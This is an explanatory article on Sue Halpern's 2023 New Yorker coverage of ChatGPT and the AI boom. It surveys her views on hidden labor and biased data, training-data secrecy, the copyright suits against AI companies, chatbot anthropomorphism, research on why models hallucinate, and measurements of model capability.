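# Sue Halpern's New Yorker coverage of ChatGPT and the generative AI boom

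## Who Sue Halpern is and what she wrote about AI

Sue Halpern is an American journalist and novelist who covered artificial intelligence for The New Yorker in 2023, the first full year in which the public could use ChatGPT. The success of ChatGPT, a chatbot that answers typed questions in fluent prose, brought a rush of money and attention to generative AI, which produces new text, images, sound or code. Halpern approached the boom sceptically. She had already reviewed books on privacy and documentaries about Facebook for The New York Review of Books, and she similarly asked where chatbot companies got their material and who was harmed.

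Halpern took a doctorate at Oxford in 1985 and first taught at Columbia University's College of Physicians and Surgeons, according to Penguin Random House's *Sue Halpern*, and most of her eight books are not about computers. By 2023 she was a New Yorker staff writer covering what a festival biography, Meltingpot Forum's *Sue Halpern* (2023), calls the "intersection of politics and technology". She was also scholar-in-residence at Middlebury College in Vermont, where she ran the program in narrative journalism. She still held the Middlebury post in August 2025, according to the public radio station WAMC's *Sue Halpern* (2025). She was no longer a New Yorker staff writer by June 2025, when a publisher's biography in BookBrowse's *Sue Halpern* (2025) describes her as a former staff writer without saying when she left. She has also long written for The New York Review of Books, whose contributor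 page, *Sue Halpern* (2024), listed her as a regular contributor in November 2024.

Four of her New Yorker articles concern the AI boom:

- "What We Still Don't Know About How A.I. Is Trained" (March 2023)
- "Congress Really Wants to Regulate A.I., but No One Seems to Know How" (May 2023)
- "A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human" (July 2023)
- "The Year A.I. Ate the Internet" (December 2023)

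The list may be incomplete, though a search found no later New Yorker piece by her on the subject. This account is based on other people's reports of those four articles, not their text, and on what Halpern said and wrote elsewhere. It attributes an argument to her only where one of those sources contains it.

The 2023 program of Mountainfilm, a festival in Telluride, Colorado, has one sentence on her New Yorker writing. According to Mountainfilm's *Coffee Talks*, she had written that GPT-4, the model OpenAI released in March 2023, could both enhance and diminish people's lives. The blurb also includes a warning that GPT-4 tends to be "confidently wrong", but doesn't credit it to Halpern, who made the same point in almost the same words a year later.

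### ChatGPT and how it produces text

OpenAI, a San Francisco company, released ChatGPT in November 2022. It was free and required no skill beyond typing. The pharmacologist Homolak (2023), in *Opportunities and risks of ChatGPT in medicine, science, and academic publishing*, repeated the user figures then circulating, but qualified them with "allegedly". ChatGPT was said to have gained more than a million users within days and 100 million within two months, which would have made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history.

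ChatGPT ran on a large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from a lot of text to predict what comes next. The program cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It then uses the tokens so far to calculate every known token's probability of coming next. After "the cat sat on the", to make up some numbers, "mat" might get 0.4, "floor" 0.1 and "parliament" almost 0. The program picks one, usually a likely one, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation on the longer text. A reply of two hundred words takes a few hundred rounds.

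The probabilities come from training. The training program shows the model a stretch of real text, hides the next token and checks the probability *p* that the model gave to the correct one. The penalty is −log *p*. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.7 if the model gave the correct token an even chance and about 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. The program then slightly changes the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and moves on to the next stretch of text. Homolak puts the number of parameters in ChatGPT at 175 billion. *The New Associationism* (2026) points out that networks of this kind start with virtually no information about their task. Nearly everything a model can do therefore depends on its training data, the text and other material it learns from.

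A model with only this training continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. OpenAI therefore made GPT-3.5, a model from early 2022, act more like a helpful assistant, largely through two further rounds of training. In the supervised round, the model learned to imitate sample answers. In the reinforcement learning round, people compared several of the model's answers, and training pushed it towards the sort they preferred.

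No step in this procedure checks whether a sentence is true. *Fabrication and errors in the bibliographic citations generated by ChatGPT*, a study of the references that ChatGPT invents, describes it as fundamentally a tool for processing language rather than information. That is a fair description of the 2022 product, but a good predictor of text still gets many facts right, because most text that mentions the capital of France, for example, names Paris. Errors arise where the data are sparse or muddled, and the model produces them by the same steps and in the same assured tone as correct answers. A false statement that a model presents as fact is usually called a hallucination.

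The general method was public knowledge in 2022, though few users knew it. *Turning Language Model Training from Black Box into a Sandbox* (2026), a study in which students trained their own small models, describes LLMs as still black boxes to most learners. Finding out what material a company had used to train a particular model was much harder than learning the general method, and lawsuits over that material soon followed.

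### What she said and wrote elsewhere

Halpern discussed ChatGPT in an interview on April 5, 2023, shortly after her first New Yorker article on the list. The published summary, The Vermont Conversation's *Journalist Sue Halpern on threats to democracy* (2023), is mostly about elections, particularly her alarm at a Vermont bill to allow internet voting. AI came up as another danger to elections. "My biggest concern is that it's going to be used for disinformation," she said, with an already fractured political life in mind.

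Halpern gives her views at much greater length in two essays for The New York Review of Books: "The Human Costs of AI" (October 21, 2021), published about a year before ChatGPT, and "The Coming Tech Autocracy" (November 7, 2024), published two years after it. Each essay reviews four books, so not all of the material is her own. Much of the evidence in the first comes from *Atlas of AI* by the researcher Kate Crawford, and much of that in the second from *Code Dependent* by the journalist Madhumita Murgia. Halpern's own opinions are clearest where she judges the books. For example, when the computer scientist Daniela Rus writes that AI automates tasks and not jobs, Halpern calls this "a semantic feint", since jobs are made of tasks. She has a point, but so does Rus, because a job that loses one task may survive on the others.

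In both essays, Halpern complains that AI looks immaterial and automatic only because what it requires is hidden, most plainly human labor. In 2021 she wrote about the poorly paid workers who tag audio clips and label images so that software can learn from them. In 2024 she drew on Murgia's reporting to describe particular workers, including displaced Syrian doctors who were teaching AI to recognize prostate cancer and young people in Kenya who marked up photographs for self-driving cars. Other workers in Kenya, under a subcontract for Meta, watched footage of dismembered bodies and child abuse to filter it out, and many had nightmares for months or years afterwards. Halpern added that people elsewhere did the same kind of work for OpenAI.

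She wrote about data just as consistently. In the 2021 essay she pointed out that language models were trained partly on the seized emails of Enron employees, who had never agreed to it. She also discussed Crawford's argument that no collection of text is neutral, and gave an example. Amazon built a system to score job applicants and trained it on the résumés of people it had hired over the previous ten years. Nearly all of them were men, and the system recommended only men. The example is well chosen because it shows simply how software can discriminate against women without anyone writing a rule to do so. In 2024 she returned to bias, describing an algorithm that directed more health care to white patients than to Black patients. Its designers had used past spending on a patient as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed.

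Secrecy makes such faults hard to contest. In 2021 Halpern gave the example of credit scores, which lenders might soon base partly on social media data that nobody outside the company could inspect or correct. In 2024 she asked how someone denied parole or benefits by a machine could appeal to it when it would always give the same answer.

Her environmental figures need more care because they seem inconsistent. In the first essay, she cited an estimate that building and training a single language system emitted as much carbon as about five cars over their lifetimes. In the second, she cited an estimate that training GPT-3 emitted as much as driving a car to the moon and back, some 435,000 miles, and that GPT-4's footprint was three hundred times larger. If a car lasts about 150,000 miles, the moon trip equals about three car lifetimes, which would mean GPT-3 emitted less carbon than an earlier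 and much smaller system. Such estimates vary a great deal with what the researchers count, which Halpern didn't mention.

Her view of what the technology could do changed more than anything else between the essays. In 2021 she had asked GPT-3, the forerunner of ChatGPT's model, for an essay called "The Future of Humanity". The result seemed sophisticated if not read too closely. One passage read "There was a time when the future was certain", followed by a claim that this time was ending. She judged it vacuous because it was a collection of the words and phrases one might expect to find in such an essay.

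A single prompt and reply is weak evidence, but Halpern had the mechanism right, because producing the words one might expect is very nearly what an LLM's training rewards. Those words can still have substance. A program that predicts well enough what a good answer to a law question looks like will give good answers to law questions. In the 2024 essay, Halpern herself lists passing the bar exam among the "seemingly magical abilities" of ChatGPT and its successors, along with composing poetry and writing code.

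That list is also evidence against another claim she made in 2021. Following *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence* by the computer scientist Erik J. Larson, whose case she found convincing, she argued that machines cannot jump domains: Aiva, a program that composes music, can't drive a car, and AlphaGo, which beat the best human players at Go, can't play chess. Both examples were sound, but those programs were built for a single purpose. A chatbot that handles poetry, law and code jumps between domains in any ordinary sense of the phrase. She also wrote in 2021 that AI with human-level intelligence remained "thus far" the stuff of science fiction. The later essay doesn't address that subject.

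If anything, Halpern was too trusting of economic forecasts. In 2024 she cited an estimate that AI would add close to $16 trillion to the world economy by 2030 as evidence of how lucrative generative AI would be. In 2021 she had given almost the same number, $15.7 trillion, and attributed it to the consultancy PricewaterhouseCoopers. Both figures appear to come from the same forecast. If so, it predates ChatGPT and is not evidence of what ChatGPT changed.

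Halpern's worry about disinformation in the Vermont interview reappears in her 2024 writing, this time with examples. Elon Musk had posted a manipulated video of Kamala Harris on X, the social media site he owns, without labeling it as fake, and a doctored picture of Donald Trump wading through floodwater had spread after Hurricane Helene. The same passage also points to a different harm, reporting that 98 percent of the deepfakes (fabricated images or video of real people) found online in 2023 were pornography, and that 99 percent of those depicted women. By that count, political fakes were a very small part of the total, but the count doesn't measure reach, and a single fake of a candidate can reach millions of people.

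Her view of the main danger also changed. She ended the 2021 essay by warning that people who admired these systems without reservation would hand over their curiosity and autonomy to a "narrow, algorithmically driven vision of what counts". Three years later, her concern was the industry's wealth and political influence. She opened with the Silicon Valley investors who were backing Trump's campaign, accused the companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules that govern it to its own advantage, and closed with the fear that their owners would gather enough money and power to decide what was best for everyone else.

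The first essay barely discusses remedies, although one of the books under review, Simon Chesterman's *We, the Robots?*, is about regulation. In the second, Halpern discusses several. She was most intrigued by a proposal from Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham, to license AI engineers as doctors are licensed, with malpractice suits for those who fall short. Halpern liked that it needed neither the companies' consent nor a new government agency, but she thought it no more likely to happen than the others.

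## Secret training data and copyright

Halpern's first New Yorker article on the AI boom, "What We Still Don't Know About How A.I. Is Trained", appeared in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4. A search found no openly available account of its argument. The title refers to a real gap in public knowledge, which is easy to identify because OpenAI's long paper on GPT-4 listed what it left out.

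### What OpenAI disclosed about GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes the sources of the model's training data almost entirely in one sentence, which lists "publicly available data (such as internet data)" and data licensed from other firms. OpenAI also confirmed that GPT-4 was a transformer, the standard kind of network for language models, and that its training combined next-token prediction with human feedback. The company withheld the model's size, the hardware, the amount of computation, the details of the training method and how it constructed the dataset.

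The phrase "publicly available" can mislead, because it means that anyone can reach the material, not that the owner allows copying. Copyrighted material can be publicly available, as with a newspaper article on an open website or, in a loose sense, a pirated novel.

OpenAI had been somewhat more open about GPT-3. Its 2020 paper on that model listed the parts of the training data and their proportions, although it identified two only as "Books1" and "Books2". In its GPT-4 report, OpenAI gave two reasons for withholding such details, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models". It said it planned to give outside parties further details so they could advise it on how to weigh those concerns against the scientific value of openness. *Fundamentals of Generative Large Language Models and Perspectives in Cyber-Defense* (2023) criticized the report for omitting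 almost all the details needed to understand the model's architecture. Researchers had to make educated guesses about the size of the model and its dataset from clues such as OpenAI's chart of how performance improved with computation.

### What outsiders could not check

Researchers can partly test a model for bias without seeing its training data. For example, they can send it pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name and compare the replies. But the test finds only the biases that someone thought to look for, and it doesn't reveal their cause, which might be the original text or later human feedback. Amazon's hiring program, which Halpern wrote about in 2021, can serve as an example of bias learned from data only because people knew whose résumés it was trained on.

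Secret training data makes test scores harder to check. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions for measuring what models can do, and if the questions were in the training data, a model may be recalling answers instead of working them out. The usual check is to search the training data for the text of each question, remove any questions found there and score the model again. If the score barely changes, the model probably didn't get it by recalling answers, though the search can miss reworded copies of questions.

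Only someone who holds the training data can check whether it contains the test problems. OpenAI checked for GPT-4 and found that a minority of the exam problems were in the training data, so it ran each exam again without them and reported the lower of the two scores. It also found that parts of BIG-bench, a large collection of test tasks, had got into the training data by accident, and it left that benchmark out of its results. It disclosed that it had trained GPT-4 on part of the practice set for GSM-8K, a school mathematics benchmark on which the model scored 92 percent. These disclosures were candid, but outsiders had to take them on trust. For one measurement, OpenAI used private company code that it knew was not in the training data. An outside tester can't be sure of that for anything already on the internet.

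A novelist can test whether a model was trained on her novel by giving it a passage and asking it to continue. If it reproduces several pages, the text was almost certainly in the training data, perhaps through someone else's copy. If it doesn't, she has learned very little, because models can't repeat most of their training data word for word. Asking the model directly is no better, since it has no list of its sources. She would need the company's records, and in the United States the usual way to get those is to sue. Even a lawsuit may not produce them easily. In November 2025, according to Law360 (2025), a magistrate judge had to order OpenAI's in-house lawyers to share their internal messages about deleted training datasets.

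### The case for secrecy

OpenAI's competitive reason is serious. Choosing, cleaning and mixing data takes skill and money, and a rival who knew the details would get the benefit for free. The safety reason follows from this, because the same details would help people who might be less careful with a powerful model.

Both reasons are much stronger for keeping methods secret than for keeping sources secret. A rival gains little from learning that OpenAI copied a particular novel, and it is hard to see how the names of newspapers would help anyone do harm. A company could fairly reply that a full list of sources, with the quantity taken from each, is a large part of the method. But it could publish the names without the quantities, or let auditors inspect the data in confidence, which is close to what OpenAI itself had proposed. OpenAI may also have wanted to avoid lawsuits, a motive it did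 not mention, since a public list of copyrighted works would identify potential plaintiffs.

Some companies disclose far more than others. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores 13 developers on 100 indicators, from data to effects on society. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image company Midjourney each scored 14. IBM's score shows that a developer can satisfy nearly every indicator and stay in business. But IBM is a favorable case because it sells to other businesses, and the four companies of that kind were considerably more open than the rest.

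The index's average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025, or 40 according to Stanford University's announcement (2025). Some of the fall may come from the scoring, because the researchers added indicators and made others harder to meet. Some of it reflects real changes in conduct. Meta lost 29 points, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* points out that the company had published no technical report for Llama 4. Training data was a weak area in all three editions of the index.

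### Fair use and the suits against OpenAI

The Authors Guild, an organization of American writers, sued OpenAI together with a group of novelists in September 2023. The New York Times sued OpenAI and its partner Microsoft that December. Both suits now belong to a combined proceeding before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan. OpenAI's main defense is fair use, the US legal doctrine that allows some uses of copyrighted work without permission. Under section 107 of the Copyright Act, a court weighs four factors:

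1. The purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose instead of replacing the original.
2. The nature of the work. Fiction gets more protection than factual writing.
3. How much of the work the user took.
4. The effect on the market for the work.

AI companies copy whole works for profit, which seems to weaken their defense, so they rely heavily on the argument that the copying is transformative. They argue that training shows the books to nobody and only uses them to adjust a model's parameters, producing a tool for writing new text. The Copyright Alliance (2026), a rightsholders' group, told Judge Stein that training has no transformative purpose and that such a purpose wouldn't settle the matter anyway. It relied on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision against the Andy Warhol Foundation, which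 had licensed Warhol's portrait of the musician Prince to a magazine. The Court held that this licensing served much the same purpose as the photograph Warhol had worked from.

The alliance also argued that a market in licenses for AI training already exists, so a company that copies without paying does measurable harm. The usual answer is that this argument is circular, because an owner loses a license fee only if the law required a license.

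Training is only one of the acts in dispute. To train a model, a company copies works to its own servers, where readers don't see them. A chatbot that later gives a user three paragraphs of a newspaper article has made another copy, and a court could excuse the first copy but not the second. The Times's complaint included examples of GPT-4 reproducing long passages of its articles almost word for word. OpenAI called such output a rare bug and accused the newspaper of manipulating the prompts. Newer chatbots also fetch web pages and draw on them in their answers, which doesn't depend on training. In a brief it asked to file in October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, says that training ChatGPT's models was likely fair use but that fetching pages and reproducing them likely isn't (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times*).

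### The rulings so far

Two judges on the same federal court in California ruled on chatbot training within days of each other in June 2025. In Bartz v. Anthropic, three authors had sued the developer of the Claude chatbot. Judge William Alsup held that training on lawfully acquired books was fair use, and so was scanning print books that Anthropic had bought. He held that it was not fair use to download millions of books from two pirate libraries and keep them in a permanent collection.

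Anthropic settled the piracy claims for $1.5 billion, and a second judge gave final approval on July 20, 2026. National Law Review's *AI vs. Authors Update* (2026) sets out the terms. The fund covers about 482,000 books at roughly $3,100 each, or about $2,860 after lawyers' fees and costs. An author may have to share that with a publisher. By April, copyright owners had filed claims for 91.3 percent of the books. Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. The authors gave up only their claims over past copying, so they can still sue over Claude's output or anything Anthropic did from August 25, 2025 onwards.

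Accounts differ on whether Anthropic trained Claude on pirated books. Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the settlement as payment for using pirated copies to train the chatbot. But according to National Law Review, Anthropic told the court that the pirated datasets were not in the training data of any model it had released commercially. The settled claims concerned downloading and copying, so Anthropic would have owed money even if no commercial model had been trained on the files.

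In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the company, but with evident reluctance. He thought training on copyrighted books without permission would usually be illegal, and that these authors had lost because they argued the wrong points and offered too little evidence. Contreras (2026), a law professor at the University of Utah, attributes the loss to "poor lawyering".

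The two judges disagreed most sharply about market dilution. Suppose a model trained on thousands of romance novels generates millions of new ones, none of which copies an existing book, and sales of human-written romance novels fall. Alsup thought this would not count as harm under the fourth fair use factor, and compared the authors' complaint to objecting that schools teach children to write. Chhabria found the comparison inapt because no schoolchild can flood a market. Authors Alliance's *Meta Wins on Fair Use for Now* (2025) notes that he had pressed the point repeatedly at the hearing. Chhabria is right about the scale, but whether copyright law protects authors against competition from books that copy nothing is a separate question. Fenwick's *Two Federal Courts Rule That Reproduction of Books to Train LLMs* finds Alsup's answer consistent with earlier decisions in that circuit.

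The Meta case continues on narrower claims. Meta got books through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which a computer can upload pieces of a file to strangers while it downloads the rest. In March 2026 Chhabria let the authors add a claim that Meta's uploads had helped other people infringe copyright. They also wanted to appeal the fair use ruling immediately, but in July he made them wait until it could be appealed with other cases in a "tidy package", as Law360's *Kadrey et al v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) reports.

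The first appeals court to rule on AI training decided against the developer. ROSS Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a search engine that answered legal questions with passages from court opinions. To train it to pick relevant passages, a contractor wrote some 25,000 memos and based many of the questions in them on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Thomson Reuters' Westlaw service. On September 29, Judge Montgomery-Reeves wrote for the court in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc* (2026) that copying 2,243 headnotes was not fair use, because ROSS had used them for a very similar purpose and meant to compete directly with Westlaw.

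*Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026) gives the Copyright Alliance's reading of the decision. The nonprofit Authors Alliance, in *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026), thinks the court misapplied merger, the rule that copyright doesn't protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea. The judges stressed that ROSS's program wasn't generative AI, and their decision doesn't bind courts in New York or California. If other courts adopt its reasoning, it should help newspapers more than novelists, because a chatbot that answers questions about the news competes with a newspaper somewhat as ROSS competed with Westlaw.

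That is one reason to watch Judge Stein's case. OpenAI and Microsoft have asked him to rule for them without a trial, and he had not decided by early November 2026, according to Rijo. The publishers claim rights to 10.8 million works. US law ordinarily sets minimum damages of $750 for each work infringed, so a complete win for the publishers could cost OpenAI and Microsoft more than $8 billion, though the court might well count fewer works than the publishers do.

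The US government supports OpenAI. In a September 1 filing, the Justice Department told the judge that training is fair use. Sag (2026), in *DOJ Enters the AI Copyright Fight*, stresses that the department kept training separate from any infringing output. Sag, a law professor, mostly agrees with the department and filed a brief on the same side. Albanese (2026), in *U.S. Department of Justice Files Legal Brief*, reports that the department also warned that paid licensing would put American companies at a competitive disadvantage. This argument is about industrial policy and doesn't fit easily under any of the four fair use factors.

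Many other cases are pending. *Map of Copyright Litigation v. AI cos in United States* (2026), a running tally by ChatGPT Is Eating the World, lists 138 cases at the end of August. Some have partly settled, including the record companies' suits against the music generators Suno and Udio.

### What companies must now disclose

The EU's AI Act now requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of their training content. The rule has applied to new models since August 2025, and companies have until August 2027 to comply for older ones. Companies fill in an official template, in which they name the large public datasets they used and list the web domains they took the most material from, normally the top 10 percent.

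The Act also requires a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which lets owners opt their works out of commercial data mining. Recital 106, part of the Act's preamble, extends that duty to models trained outside Europe. *Justice Department sides with OpenAI in publishers' copyright fight* (Constantin, 2026) presents the recital as aimed directly at the American position. On that reading, OpenAI would still be subject to European opt-outs if it won in New York, although a recital guides the interpretation of a law and isn't binding by itself.

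California's AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover who owns or supplied the data, whether it includes copyrighted material or personal information, and whether the developer bought or licensed it.

A newspaper might learn from the European summary that a company had scraped its website. A novelist could learn from the Californian summary that a model's training data included copyrighted books, but neither law requires the company to name her books. The authors in the Bartz settlement got a list of titles by suing, but it records the books Anthropic downloaded, which may not be the ones Claude was trained on.

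## Human-seeming chatbots, false answers and claims about ability

In July 2023 Halpern published "A New Generation of Robots Seems Increasingly Human". No freely available source found so far describes its argument. Coverage of chatbots tends to conflate how human a machine seems with whether its statements are true and what work it can do, largely because chatbots use language fluently. Someone who talks easily about contract law has usually studied it, so readers are inclined to assume that a fluent chatbot is knowledgeable too. Halpern didn't assume this in 2021, when she closely read GPT-3's essay on the future of humanity and found it empty.

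### Why chatbots seem human

Human-seeming design means choices of voice, name, manner or body that lead people to treat a machine as a person. In a chatbot, these choices can be small. Unlike a search engine, it calls itself "I", apologizes, remembers the name of the user's dog and, in voice mode, seems to pause for breath.

People need little encouragement to treat a computer as a person. In 1966 the MIT computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist mostly by turning the user's statements back into questions. His secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room so she could talk to it alone. In the 1990s Clifford Nass and colleagues asked people to rate a computer they had just worked with. People gave kinder ratings when they entered them on that computer than on a different one, as if to spare its feelings.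 The usual explanation is that people react socially out of habit, whatever they know about the machine, because until recently anything that could hold a conversation was a person.

Sherry Turkle, an MIT professor, thinks this habit can do harm. *Artificial Intimacy Is Changing Who We Are* (Hayes, 2026), an interview about her book on the subject, quotes her worry that "we start to judge our human interactions by what the chatbot can deliver". A chatbot is never tired or busy and needs no favors in return, so friends may start to seem like hard work. Turkle's book covers extreme cases, such as people who decide a chatbot is their soulmate, as well as the more ordinary ways everyday use might wear away social skills. Her objection grows stronger as the simulation improves, so evidence that people enjoy chatbots doesn't answer it.

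The best argument for companion chatbots is that many lonely people have no friends they would neglect by using one. In experiments led by Julian De Freitas of Harvard Business School, talking to a companion chatbot reduced people's loneliness about as much as talking to another person. Care homes have tried something similar with robots. In *Use of a Robotic Seal as a Therapeutic Tool to Improve Dementia Symptoms*, Moyle and colleagues (2017) tested Paro, a furry robot that moves and makes sounds when stroked, on 415 people with dementia in Australia. Some residents got Paro, some got the same seal with its robotics switched off, and the rest got their usual care. On video, residents with Paro were less agitated than those with usual care, though a standard questionnaire showed no difference. Paro did better than the switched-off seal only at keeping residents' attention, so some of the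 benefit may have come from having a soft toy to hold.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) is the most informative trial of how chatbots affect users. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice with personal, impersonal or open-ended conversation. Voice users at first seemed less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text users, but the advantage shrank among heavy users. Across the groups, people who used ChatGPT more tended to be lonelier, socialize less and depend more on the chatbot.

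That last finding may not support Turkle, because the researchers didn't assign how much people used the chatbot, and lonely people may simply talk to chatbots more. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so it can't show whether having one is better than having none. It also lasted only four weeks, which is short for the slow change in expectations that Turkle has in mind.

### Why models hallucinate

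False answers come from how companies train and test their models, not from how human a chatbot seems, so one with a flat, mechanical voice could still invent a reference. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them OpenAI researchers, describe asking the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave July 3, June 15 and January 1, all of them wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

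A model can learn to spell because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday wasn't in its training data, the model can only guess or decline to answer. Alan Turing found that the share of items in a sample that appear exactly once is roughly the chance that the next item will be new, which gives an estimate of how often such gaps will come up.

To put numbers on this, suppose the training data contains 100 million statements of birthdays, and 20 million of them are about people whose birthday appears only once. Then about 20 percent of similar questions will be about people whose birthday isn't in the data at all. A guess has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, so a model that always guesses will get nearly all of those questions wrong, and its overall error rate will be about 20 percent. Kalai and colleagues prove a version of this. With at least 99 percent probability,

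error rate ≥ *s* − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

where *s* is the share of statements that appear once, *N* is the number of statements and δ measures how poorly the model's probabilities match the data. In the example, the two middle terms subtract about two percentage points, which leaves a minimum of 18 percent less δ. Training a model to predict text tends to make δ small. The result therefore applies to a model that has learned its data well, even if the data contains no mistakes.

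The theory explains wrong birthdays better than it explains some of ChatGPT's best-known errors. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023), an earlier version of the argument, found no such statistical pressure for facts that usually appear more than once in the training data, such as references to books and articles. Invented references must therefore have some other cause. One possibility is that the model is bad at the task. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK", while the same company's R1, which writes out its reasoning, went through the word letter by letter and found one.

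Later training can teach a chatbot to admit that it doesn't know, but the usual tests discourage this because they give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than "I don't know" scores. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular benchmarks and found nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

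They propose that each test state a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the deduction is nine points, and the birthday guess loses almost nine points on average. Even a model that is 80 percent confident should decline to answer, because its expected score is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9, or −1. At a threshold of 0.5, the deduction is one point, and the same model should answer because its expected score is 0.6.

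This explanation is rather convenient for OpenAI, since it puts much of the blame on tests that the whole industry uses. But a company can choose to accept a lower score, and OpenAI's own figures, published with the paper in September 2025, suggest that it would lose little accuracy. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, its o4-mini model almost never declined to answer, and it got 24 percent right and 75 percent wrong. The newer GPT-5-thinking-mini declined 52 percent of the questions and got 22 percent right and 26 percent wrong, about a third as many errors. These figures show that declining to answer can greatly reduce errors, but SimpleQA is deliberately hard and both models are now out of date, so they don't show how often a chatbot is wrong in ordinary use in 2026.

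### Fluent text and real ability

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues made the best-known case against reading understanding into fluent text in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). "Stochastic" means governed by chance. They argued that a language model learns which words tend to go together from training data that contains words but not the things the words are about. A listener normally works out what a speaker means, but a model means nothing by its text, so readers supply whatever sense they find in it. They also warned that datasets had grown too large for anyone to document properly, a problem that companies' secrecy has since made worse.

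This is hard to test as a claim about understanding, because someone who believes that meaning requires an intention can accept any result a model achieves and still deny that it understood anything. But the parrot comparison also implies that a model can only rearrange what people have already written, which is now false. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model of that name had already helped to solve long-standing open problems in mathematics when it launched. Nobody had written down the solutions for it to copy. It also scored 98 percent on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems.

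Training has also changed since 2021. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) explains that reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in mathematics and coding, where a computer can check the answer. A model trained this way learns from whether its program works as well as from which words usually come next, so the 2021 description fits it less well.

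METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's "time horizon", which is how long skilled people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

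A model with a 27-hour horizon fails half the time on tasks that take a person 27 hours, so it can't do every job of that length. The human times are also uncertain. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) calculated that a systematic error in those times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would turn 27 hours into 12 or 62. The doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis, though ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had biased the results by using stronger people on the harder tasks. The fast growth is therefore much better established than any particular horizon.

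*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalyzed 228 tasks and found that those taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than those taking 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. This makes the early growth on METR's graph somewhat less impressive, but current models are far past that range.

Sceptics have a stronger case on work that a computer cannot mark. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving at the design task, where METR rates newer models such as Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

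The companies' internal results also look less impressive than the graph. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that projections based on METR's work give horizons, at an 80 percent success rate, 33 times longer than OpenAI found on its internal work and 41 times longer than Google found. Those ratios are shaky because Naam uses estimates that other people derived from a separate index of benchmark scores, not horizons that METR measured. But OpenAI reports that its models do worse on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

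Companies often leave this gap out of their claims. When OpenAI launched Astra, its president, Greg Brockman, said that AGI had arrived, according to the newsletter Latent Space. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means a system that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe how the research group Epoch AI tested Astra and five other models on 11 tasks from its own work. Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 did best. On average they met 65 percent of the requirements that Epoch sets for its staff, according to Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, and Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work had an employee submitted it.

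Epoch repeated the exercise in November with newer models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that again none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models matched a contractor at analyzing a data center. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 82 percent, even though the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores.

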